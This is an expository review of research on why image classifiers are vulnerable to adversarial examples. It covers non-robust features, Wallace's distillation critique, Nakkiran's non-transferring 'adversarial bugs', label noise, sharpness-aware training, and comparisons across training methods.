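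The earlier worked example can illustrate this argument numerically. In that example, x₁ has mean y, and the much less noisy x₂ has mean 0.1y. To make a shifted-target set, we give each object the opposite label t = −y and move both measurements by 0.2 towards t. Now x₁ has mean −0.8t, which points away from t, while x₂ has mean 0.1t, the same as for a real member of class t. The best rule for this set predicts the sign of −0.8x₁ + 40x₂. This rule classifies 93.1% of unaltered objects correctly, even though every training label was wrong.

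The outcome changes if we replace x₂ with x₃, which has the same spread but no relation to the class. A first classifier that relies on x₁ + 40x₃ is just as easy to attack. The attack gives x₃ a mean of 0.2t, and the new classifier learns −0.8x₁ + 80x₃. It classifies only 42.2% of unaltered objects correctly, which is worse than guessing.

### How much the networks learned from what people can see

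A network trained on the shifted-target set will classify a normal cat as a deer if it learned from the visible content, and as a cat if it learned from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested the same network against both the correct labels and the shifted ones. Its answers matched the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 6% of its answers would have matched the shifted label, so it had also learned something from the visible content, but considerably less than from the perturbations.

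PGD used 100 steps to raise the first network's confidence in each altered image's new label as far as possible. The fragile features in the altered set may therefore match their labels more consistently than they do in normal photographs, so this comparison doesn't measure how much a network relies on those features when it trains on normal photographs.

When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the pattern reversed. A new network trained on that version of the shifted-target set matched the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. The theory predicts this result because a change of size 0.5 seldom alters a robust network's answer, so the perturbations contained little that could outweigh the visible content. The control also shows that PGD noise and wrong labels together are not enough to produce the effect.

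Overfitting to the test photographs is an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later, the random-target network scored 55% and the shifted-target network 44%.

### Leakage of robust features

A perturbation towards "deer" might also make an image slightly more like a deer in ways that a robust network would recognise. In the random-target set, where the visible content otherwise doesn't help predict the label, a classifier could learn from even this slight change. Goh (2019) set out to measure the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

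The worked example shows that the worry is reasonable. If t is random and we shift both measurements by 0.2 towards it, the robust measurement x₁ has a mean of 0.2t, and its sign agrees with the label for only 54.8% of the training objects. A classifier trained on x₁ alone would still learn to predict its sign, which is right for 84.1% of unaltered objects. A weak correlation in training can produce a good classifier because the correlation is much stronger in the normal data. In the shifted-target set, x₁ usually has the opposite sign to the label, so a classifier trained on x₁ alone would be right for only 15.9% of unaltered objects.

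For CIFAR-10, Goh took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, one for each class. Because the features are linear, Goh could prove that they are robust to changes of L2 size 0.25. Goh then trained two linear models that could use only these ten features, one on the random-target set and one on the shifted-target set. On normal test photographs, the random-target model was 23.5% accurate and the shifted-target model was 6.81% accurate.

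Goh's essay describes the first result as 23.5% out of a total of 88%, and the second as 6.81% out of 44%. The 44% is the CIFAR-10 figure for the shifted-target set, rounded up. The 88% doesn't match the CIFAR-10 figure for the random-target set, which was 63.3%. It does match the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, so it may come from the wrong column of the original table, although Goh also rebuilt the set independently and could have obtained a different total. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the ten features contributed 13.5 points above chance. This leak is about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy if the total is 63.3%, and about a sixth if it is 88%.

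Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound, since non-linear robust features might leak more. It may also overstate the leak, because it measures what a model could learn from robust features alone, and a network with access to stronger non-robust features may make little use of the robust ones. In the control with the adversarially trained network, training on a random-target set built from that network's perturbations gave 25.2% accuracy, which suggests a leak of similar size.

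The objection fails for the shifted-target set, where the robust features start out strongly tied to the wrong class and a small nudge cannot reverse that link. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed it partly for this reason. Goh's result of 6.81%, which is below chance, confirms that the robust features remained misleading, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

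### Learning from a network's mistakes

The basic result is easy to reproduce, but its meaning is disputed. The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper and published them with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in their overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that Goh and Nakkiran each independently rebuilt the mislabelled sets and obtained the effect, though both had begun as sceptics. Other researchers repeated it on CIFAR-10 in 2026 and have extended it to medical images.

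A classifier can learn from mislabelled images even when they contain no adversarial perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then ran it on the 50,000 training photographs, kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, and labelled each with the network's incorrect prediction. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

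In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST and then used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, though its training data contained no digits. Wallace concludes that training on mislabelled adversarial examples is a special case of distillation from errors. The labels leak information about the trained network that produced them, which lets a new network partly reconstruct the original.

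In reply, Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two meanings of distillation. The new network could not have copied the old one's parameters, because the experiments also worked between networks of different designs. It could have acquired the old network's features, but that is the same as their own hypothesis. A network that copies useless features will classify new photographs badly, so distillation can succeed only if the copied features are useful. They suggest that Wallace's networks learned in the same way. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on such errors will learn a real, though imperfect, cue for frogs.

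The reply is right about usefulness. But the green background is a visible cue that survives any small perturbation, so Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without using non-robust features. Good accuracy after training on wrong labels therefore shows that the features were fragile only if a tiny perturbation is all that connects each image to its label, as in the adversarial sets. Wallace's mislabelled photographs already contained something that had misled the network, whereas the targets in the adversarial sets were chosen without regard to how much a photograph resembles the target class.

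Wallace also gives a small example with nothing general to learn. A network memorised random labels for 32 random points in a square. Wallace then made adversarial examples from the points and trained a second network on them, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The second network gave 23 of the original 32 points their original labels, so perturbations can pass on what a network has merely memorised. But Wallace tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised, while the CIFAR-10 experiments used photographs that neither network had seen. Only accuracy on unseen photographs shows that the perturbations contain something predictive about the classes.

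Engstrom and colleagues add that distillation alone doesn't explain which adversarial examples a network can learn from. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool the first network as thoroughly as the usual kind, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. If any inputs labelled by the first network were enough to reconstruct it, those examples should have worked too.

### Predictive patterns that need no attack

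Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who also contributed to the *Distill* discussion, accepted the result but thought it less new than it appeared. Researchers who study distribution shift (differences between a model's training data and the data it is later used on) already held that models fail because they depend on superficial correlations. Hendrycks and Gilmer see adversarial examples as the worst case of such a shift, and non-robust features as one example of these correlations.

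In one experiment, researchers passed ImageNet photographs through an extreme high-pass filter, which removes the smooth variations in brightness that make up recognisable shapes and keeps only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look uniformly grey to people, but networks trained and tested on them chose the right class out of 1,000 about half the time. This bears on Wallace's objection because the experiment used the original human labels and involved no attack or earlier network to distil. The photographs themselves must therefore contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. The experiment does not show that a network uses those patterns when clearer ones are available, or that an adversary limited to ε could reverse them.

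Hendrycks and Gilmer also warn that resistance to small perturbations is a narrow kind of robustness. In tests they cite, adversarial training made networks less sensitive to changes in fine and medium detail but more sensitive to those in coarse detail. Accuracy on images with simulated fog, for example, fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agree that researchers should study more kinds of change. They reply that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would remove, rather than a consequence of useful features.

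Some non-robust features, like the laboratory reading described earlier, could hold in every source of data and still be easy to reverse by tampering, so it is a slight overstatement to call non-robust features just a special case.

### The link to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues could test the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn some of the same features. If it is right, some network designs should be better than others at learning the fragile features that a given network uses. Those designs should do better after training on that network's shifted-target set and, when trained normally, should be easier to fool with its adversarial examples.

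The researchers made a shifted-target set with a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition design, and trained networks of five designs on it. Separately, they trained the same five designs on normal data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The designs that had learned more from the shifted-target set were also fooled more often by the transferred examples. The relation held when the researchers counted a transfer as successful only if the second network gave the wrong label the attack had aimed for. Nakkiran had suggested this stricter test, which matters because a general tendency to make errors on perturbed images would not produce one particular wrong label.

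The comparison covers only five designs, which differ in more than the features they learn. A design that resembles ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures because it tends to learn similar functions of every kind, useful or not. Nakkiran's examples give the comparison some support. They do not transfer between models, and a classifier trained on them does poorly on ordinary images. When Engstrom and colleagues added them to the plot, the new point fell on the existing trend line.

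### Theory of learning from perturbations

The experiments show that a network can learn from perturbations, but they don't explain how something that looks like noise can describe a class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical account, for networks with a single hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching pixel values) is close to zero. An earlier theorem shows that after long training such a network classifies an input z by the sign of

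$$F(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k\,y_k\,\langle x_k,z\rangle$$

where y_k is the label of x_k, +1 or −1, the λ_k are positive weights and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The most effective perturbation of size ε towards target t follows the gradient of F:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,t\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\lVert\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\right\rVert}$$

The perturbation is thus a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. This sum of thousands of photographs still contains information about how the classes differ, even if it looks like noise.

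A second network then trains on the perturbed images with their targets t_n as labels. If the perturbed images are still nearly orthogonal, the second network classifies z by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\left\lVert\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\right\rVert}$$

The first term comes from the mislabelled photographs and the second from the perturbations. Each perturbation points towards its own label, so the factor t_n appears twice in its contribution and cancels, since t_n² = 1. All N perturbations therefore push the second network towards the first network's rule F. When the labels are random, the photographs' contributions mostly cancel one another. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all the training images, the first term is at most of order d/N and the second is of order d/√N, where d is the number of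 pixel values. With enough images, the second term exceeds the first and the two networks agree.

One of the original paper's reviewers asked how much the shifted-target result depends on ε. The formula shows that, in this model, the effect of the perturbations grows in proportion to ε. But the proof needs an ε of at most order √(d/N), which shrinks as the dataset grows and is far smaller than the limits used in practice. The assumption of orthogonality is also unrealistic, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and at most 3,072 vectors of their dimension can be exactly orthogonal to one another.

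*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions. It allows any data distribution and any ε, and uses a standard single-step gradient attack. However, the hidden layer must be very wide, with the number of units growing at least as fast as d². Each unit in such a network changes very little during training, which makes the mathematics tractable. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, with more weight on those that resemble the image under attack, plus a small remainder.

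Their main theorem gives conditions under which a network trained on randomly labelled adversarial examples, or even on the perturbations alone, gives the same answer as the original network. Two quantities that approximate the networks' outputs must have the same sign, and both must be far enough from zero. These conditions are easier to meet when the inputs have more dimensions. Larger perturbations, more examples and longer training also help, but only up to a point.

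These theorems explain how the second network comes to agree with the first, but not why the first is right, which fits Wallace's description of the process as distillation. In the first paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on random noise with random labels, so that it could only memorise. They added this network's perturbations to 10,000 fresh noise images, each with 10,000 values, and trained a second network on these. The second network gave 99% of the original inputs their memorised labels. As in Wallace's example with 32 points, the perturbations had passed on accidents of the training sample. The theory also doesn't establish whether the features in a perturbation are robust, a question Kumano and colleagues set aside. A weighted sum of photographs could include both robust and fragile features.

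Their tests on real images are closer to the original experiments. Using L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10 and a different network design, they obtained 77.1% accuracy from random targets, well above the original 63.3%, and 42.8% from shifted targets, almost the same as the original 43.7%. They drew each random target from the nine wrong classes, so no label was correct by chance, as some were in the original set. Networks also learned from perturbations that changed only a few pixels, reaching 54.9% with random targets but 16.8% with shifted ones.

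Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise instead of photographs, which removes any cues hidden in the photographs' backgrounds. Networks trained on this noise reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, where guessing would give 10%. On CIFAR-10 they reached only 10.2%. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from natural photographs for a network to learn anything from it that applies to them. On CIFAR-10, networks seem to learn from the perturbations only when they are added to real photographs, and neither theorem explains why.

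Studying shallow networks may not reveal the reason. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations contain only low-level features, namely the training images themselves, whereas deep networks respond to more abstract patterns that attacks probably exploit. Simple models can also make learning from wrong labels look easier than it is. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that, for two classes of normally distributed data, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong adversary has left almost all of its training data mislabelled. It also reports that this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

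## Adversarial examples that use no feature of the data

Networks can learn to recognise real deer from the perturbations that PGD makes towards "deer", so those perturbations must alter something predictive. Other adversarial examples might not, because a network could also have quirks that no other network shares and that have nothing to do with deer. Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example that works through such a quirk an "adversarial bug".

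### An attack that spares other networks

Nakkiran found a way to make adversarial bugs deliberately. The idea is that the gradient PGD follows mixes two components. If the target is "aeroplane", one component makes a picture of a dog slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. The other exploits accidents of the particular network. To separate them, Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting points. The attack searches within the usual limit for an image x′ that minimises

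$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

where f is the attacked network, the f_i are the other ten, t is the target class and y is the correct one. A change that makes the image look more like class t to all eleven networks lowers the first term but raises the second. A change that only f responds to lowers the first term at no cost.

In the earlier worked example, suppose one classifier uses x₁ + 40x₂ + 40x₃, where x₃ is pure noise, and the others use x₁ + 40x₂. The two terms of the loss pull x₂ in opposite directions, but neither opposes lowering x₃. When x₃ is lowered by 0.2, the first classifier misclassifies 84.1% of objects with label +1, while the others remain 98.7% accurate.

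Nakkiran then trained an eleventh comparison network, which was not used in the attack, and counted how often it predicted the target class. Finally, Nakkiran rebuilt the shifted-target set with each kind of perturbation and trained new networks on it. The L∞ limit was 8/255 and the L2 limit was 2.5.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training on the images: correct labels | Shifted labels |
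|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target almost as often as PGD did, but its examples rarely transferred to other networks. A network trained on them learned the visible content, so it classified normal images of cats as deer, and its accuracy was well below the 10% expected from guessing.

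The attack itself may partly explain that very low score. Its second term holds the other networks' answers steady, but it can also strengthen features of the original class, which the shifted-target set then pairs with the wrong label. A random-target set avoids this because the original class no longer predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues built one with Nakkiran's method, and a network trained on it scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing. These perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that a new network can use to recognise the target class.

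Both studies also repeated the original experiments with ordinary PGD. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% from the random-target set, close to the 63.3% reported in 2019. They obtained 33.4% from the shifted-target set, which is ten points below the 2019 figure of 43.7% but still far above chance. Nakkiran's two figures for the shifted-target set, 23.7% and 33.2%, are also lower than the 2019 figure. In Nakkiran's L∞ version, the new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, which reverses the 2019 finding. The replications support the existence of useful non-robust features, but how much a network relies on them rather than on visible content seems to depend on the attack and the network.

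### Fragility from wrong labels

Errors in the training labels are one source of a single network's quirks. Nakkiran showed this with an artificial task in which a network must tell black squares from white ones. Every pixel is near −1 in a black square and near +1 in a white one, with random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two colours perfectly, even if an adversary shifts every pixel by up to 0.9.

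Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Shifting the pixels by 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Yet the data have no fragile direction, at least under any definition that depends only on the distribution, and stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network learns the right boundary first and becomes fragile later, when it has to change its answer steeply around individual mislabelled images. Without the pixel noise, all the white images would be identical, and no network could give them different labels.

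*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1. Over a range of label-noise rates, the network fitted every wrong label and still made almost no errors on ordinary test images, but its error under attack rose sharply. In the network's second-to-last layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

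Any two of Nakkiran's white squares differ by at most 0.2 in each pixel, so a white square mislabelled "black" lies within 0.2 of every other white square. Any classifier that reproduces the wrong label is therefore vulnerable to changes of that size. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows more generally that if the labels contain any noise, a method that fits all of them will have adversarial examples almost everywhere once the dataset is large enough. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the result to raisin bread, in which the raisins are small regions of wrong answers around mislabelled points. Random changes to an input usually miss these regions, but a targeted search finds them easily.

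How much data does this take? Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a bound that holds for any data distribution and any classifier that fits every training label. Choose a bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If each label is wrong with probability η and the number of training examples m satisfies

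$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an adversary with limit ε can cause an error on at least a quarter of μ. The proof finds a set of balls that together hold much of the data and each contain a reasonable amount of it. With enough examples, every one of these balls is likely to contain a mislabelled training point. Any two points in a ball are at most ε apart, so an adversary can move other inputs in the ball onto the mislabelled point.

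With a limit of 0.2, two balls cover all the black and white squares, and about 700 training images give the guarantee with 95% probability. With a limit of 0.01, covering them takes roughly 10^3,997 balls, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any dataset that could exist. Nakkiran's network was fragile at that limit after training on 10,000 images.

Paleka and Sanyal describe the same gap for MNIST. At a limit of 0.2, the theorem would require about 10^784 images, but experiments with 50,000 already show a strong effect. The bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. For points on a high-dimensional sphere, they prove that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples with almost no adversarial risk, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion examples. Fitting wrong labels therefore doesn't force a classifier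 to be as fragile as real networks are. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks make the wrong region around each mislabelled point much larger than necessary, especially in directions where the data don't vary. They show how this can happen in a two-dimensional example, but it remains a conjecture for neural networks.

Label noise probably explains only a small part of the adversarial vulnerability of networks trained on standard image datasets. Sanyal and colleagues identified some wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and found that ordinary networks fit them while adversarially trained networks do not. But Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 9% of the labels wrong, and these were almost as robust as networks trained on the clean labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images,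 which have few neighbours for an adversary to exploit. The networks trained on clean labels were still vulnerable, so something else must account for most of their vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues also say that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

### The reply to Nakkiran

Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial bugs exist, and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples exploit features. They argue that fixing the bugs will not make networks robust as long as networks also rely on useful features that small changes can reverse. The original paper by Ilyas and colleagues also allows for other causes, but its headline claim that vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features" is less guarded.

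Engstrom and colleagues also count Nakkiran's examples as evidence for their account of transfer, because the examples fit the trend across network designs described earlier. This argument is reasonable, since Nakkiran's attack suppressed transfer directly and networks could then no longer learn from the images.

Their reading of the squares is less convincing. Networks trained on the squares without label noise are robust, which they take as further evidence that the dataset plays a role. The dataset does play a role, but through wrong labels, which are not predictive features. The squares therefore support the broad claim that vulnerability depends on the data, but they are a counterexample to any claim that it always depends on useful features.

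Nakkiran concludes that networks have both weaknesses and that the attack method determines which one we find. That leaves open how often an ordinary attack, which isn't designed to avoid transfer, produces each kind of adversarial example.

### How many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this in January 2026 by checking whether a perturbation also changes f̃, the average output of four separately trained copies of the attacked network. A large change suggests that the perturbation uses a feature the networks share, while almost no change suggests that it exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

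They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities. To calculate it, take the midpoint of the two sets, average the KL divergence of each from that midpoint, and take the square root. Confident networks produce larger distances than hesitant ones, so Crawford and colleagues divide by a typical distance for the two classes involved:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\right)}{c_{y,t}}$$

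Here c_{y,t} is the average distance between f̃'s outputs for two ordinary images, one from the original class y and one from the target class t. A value of 1 means that altering the cat image changes the four networks' outputs as much as replacing it with a real deer image would. A value near 0 means that the alteration hardly changes their outputs.

Crawford and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. The first was the training experiment described above, in which examples with low values taught a new network almost nothing. In the second, they altered adversarial examples with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that had been part of the networks' training. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples, made at a limit of 16/255, still had the target label. Only 3.9% of examples made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This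 fragility is what we would expect if the bugs do not rely on features that survive such changes.

The main experiment used 100 steps of PGD to attack CIFAR-10 networks under various L∞ limits. In each cell below, the first figure is the network's accuracy under attack, and the second is the share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10, which are the clearest bugs.

| Limit | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Standard training on the robustified set |
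|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5%; 64.3% | 79.1%; 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7%; 39.6% | 7.5%; 16.2% | – | 42.2%; 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7%; 14.5% | 0.7%; 3.8% | 78.8%; 42.8% | 9.3%; 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.7%; 0.2% | 0.6%; 0.2% | 61.6%; 36.6% | 2.0%; 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2%; 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4%; 3.5% | – |

For the standard network, nearly two thirds of successful examples were bugs at 1/255, but almost none were at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller changes than features, and that PGD tends to exploit features once the limit is large enough to alter them. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share of bugs also fell as the limit rose, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

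The 0.2% describes what PGD finds when it is free to raise the network's confidence in the target class as far as it can, not how many bugs the standard network has at 8/255. Any change allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so raising the limit can't remove a bug. Nakkiran's attack, also limited to 8/255, succeeded 98.6% of the time on a similar network with examples that rarely transferred. Most images therefore probably have adversarial examples of both kinds at that limit.

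The cut-off of 0.10 is also strict. Suppose the four networks are on average 99% confident about a cat, and would be equally confident about a real deer. If a perturbation lowers their confidence in "cat" to 90% and raises "deer" to 10%, the measure is already about 0.19, although all four might still answer "cat". Examples above the cut-off can therefore be many different mixtures of bug and feature. Crawford and colleagues say the two probably lie on a continuum. They add that the method assumes networks trained from different starting points end up with similar decision boundaries, which may not hold for every design or dataset. The theory of superposition also raises the question of whether agreement between networks proves that a feature belongs to the data.

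Adversarial training seems to protect against both kinds of adversarial example. For the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the perturbation limit had to reach about 32/255 before nearly all successful examples altered shared features. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on about 40% of images, and 36.6% of those successes were bugs, so bugs affected roughly one image in seven. For the standard network, they affected more than one in three at a limit of 3/255.

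### Removing bugs without making features robust

If bugs and non-robust features are different weaknesses, some change to training might remove one and leave the other. Crawford and colleagues looked for such a change by examining the shape of the loss around adversarial examples. The loss for the target label rose steeply when they moved in random directions from a bug, but around an example that altered shared features, it was about as flat as around a normal photograph.

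This suggested trying sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that penalises steep losses. It has the same structure as adversarial training, but the worst-case change v applies to the network's parameters instead of the image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|v\|\le r}L(\theta+v,x,y)\right]$$

Earlier work found that SAM makes networks a little more robust to small attacks without lowering their ordinary accuracy, and suggested that it does this by encouraging more robust features. Crawford and colleagues' measurements contradict that explanation. At 1/255, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. On SVHN, it cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%.

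To test the features, they used the gradients of the four comparison networks to find the smallest perturbation that also fooled the network being tested. Such a perturbation has to act on something the networks share. On CIFAR-10, its average L2 size was 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training. On SVHN, it was 0.59 with SAM and 0.65 with standard training. SAM had removed many of the bugs, and nearly all of them on SVHN, but it left the features as fragile as before.

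This is stronger evidence for two separate weaknesses than the histogram of values alone, because an intervention changed one weakness but not the other. It also supports the reply to Nakkiran, since a network with far fewer bugs still had almost no accuracy at 5/255.

### Why the robustified set gives so little robustness

The robustified set was supposed to contain only features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness in 2019. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on this set had 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. Under perturbations of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. If the images contain only robust features, it is unclear why a network that learns from them is so fragile.

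One answer is that networks trained on robustified data were much less robust than they appeared. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four network designs on a robustified version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. A small convolutional network kept 52.91% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that does not rely solely on gradients. None of the four designs kept more than 0.5% under AutoAttack, whereas the same small network with adversarial training kept 26.18%.

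Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence. As training went on, the networks gave one class a probability close to 1 for nearly every image. On correctly classified images, the loss gradient shrank towards zero, so PGD had no useful direction to follow, although adversarial examples still existed nearby. On misclassified images, the loss and its gradient grew. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered the loss on both groups.

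These networks were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped and cropped copies of the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the choice of augmentation makes a large difference. In one of the paper's tests, at 4/255, PGD left 14.35% accuracy and AutoAttack left 12.37%, so PGD overstated the robustness only slightly. Vanishing gradients can't explain the result of Crawford and colleagues either, because PGD brought accuracy down to 2.0% in their experiment.

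Li and colleagues conclude instead that robust features aren't enough to make a network robust. They think some of the vulnerability lies in the model and that only a change to the training method, such as adversarial training, can remove it. If what these networks lack is protection against adversarial bugs, most successful attacks on them should be bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that at a perturbation size of 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks were bugs, so most altered something that separately trained networks shared. The shares were 40.3% at 3/255 and 30.9% at 5/255, so bugs may explain more of the failure at those sizes.

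Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had returned. They tested this further by using the network trained on the robustified set as the filter for a second robustified set. Images rebuilt with an adversarially trained filter look like the class on their label, but the images in the second set looked much more like the random photographs they started from, as happens when the filter is an ordinary network. This evidence is visual, but it suggests that the network trained on the first set had learned patterns people can't see, even though that set was meant to contain none.

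Their explanation is that an image does not determine how a network will recognise it. The robustified images preserve the outputs of an adversarially trained network, but a new network can reach the same labels in a different way. They cite earlier studies that found that robust features are entangled with non-robust ones, and that a network can build a robust feature out of many fragile components. If so, images rebuilt to contain the robust feature will also contain its fragile components, and ordinary training, unlike adversarial training, does not discourage a network from relying on them.

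## Whether the features hold up across training methods and data shifts

The experiments so far compared networks that had all learned from labelled photographs. If such networks rely on the same pattern, it is unlikely to be an accident of one network, but it could still depend on the training method they share. It might also disappear when the data change slightly, or have no effect on people, whose vision developed very differently. Changing the training method, changing the data and testing people therefore address different senses in which a non-robust feature could be a property of the world.

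### Four ways of training

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should help under several training methods, because usefulness for classification alone can mislead. Their example is a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images with a chosen label. A network learns to give that label whenever the mark appears, although the mark has nothing to do with the class. To find out whether non-robust features are similar, they compared four methods:

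- Supervised learning trains a network to predict the labels.
- Contrastive learning makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each photograph. It trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs, and to give different photographs different outputs.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion adds random noise to a photograph and trains the network to remove it.

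Only supervised learning uses labels. To compare the methods, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, with labels, on the internal outputs of each finished network. They use "feature" in a different sense from the earlier definition, for a filter g that turns an image into another image containing only one kind of information. Let U(g, T) be the accuracy after method T has trained on the filtered images, and U(T) the accuracy after it has trained on the originals. The cross-paradigm relative usefulness of g is the lowest ratio among the four methods:

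$$\min_T\;\frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}$$

The robust features came from a robustified set. The non-robust set was similar to the 2019 control set, which used an ordinary network as the filter, but its changes were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. The paper also lists a ratio of 0.074 for non-robust features with contrastive learning on Tiny-ImageNet, which is below the stated minimum of 0.134. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake, but either would support the same conclusion. With supervised learning, the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet still had a ratio of 0.645.

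Adversarial examples showed the same division. Those made for one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks of other designs, but poorly to networks trained by another method, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, not real features of the images.

### What the comparison measures

A pattern that the other three methods overlook can still predict the class, so it can still be a useful feature under the original definition. In the earlier worked example, suppose a linear model has to compress x₁ and x₂ into one number, from which it can rebuild both with the smallest average squared error. It will keep roughly x₁ + 0.05x₂, because x₁ varies so much more. The sign of that number gives the right label for 84.3% of objects, hardly better than x₁ alone, while the best classifier uses x₁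 + 40x₂ and reaches 98.7%. The compression discards nearly all the information in x₂, the better predictor. Masked modelling and diffusion also reward accurate reconstruction, so they may lose faint patterns for the same reason.

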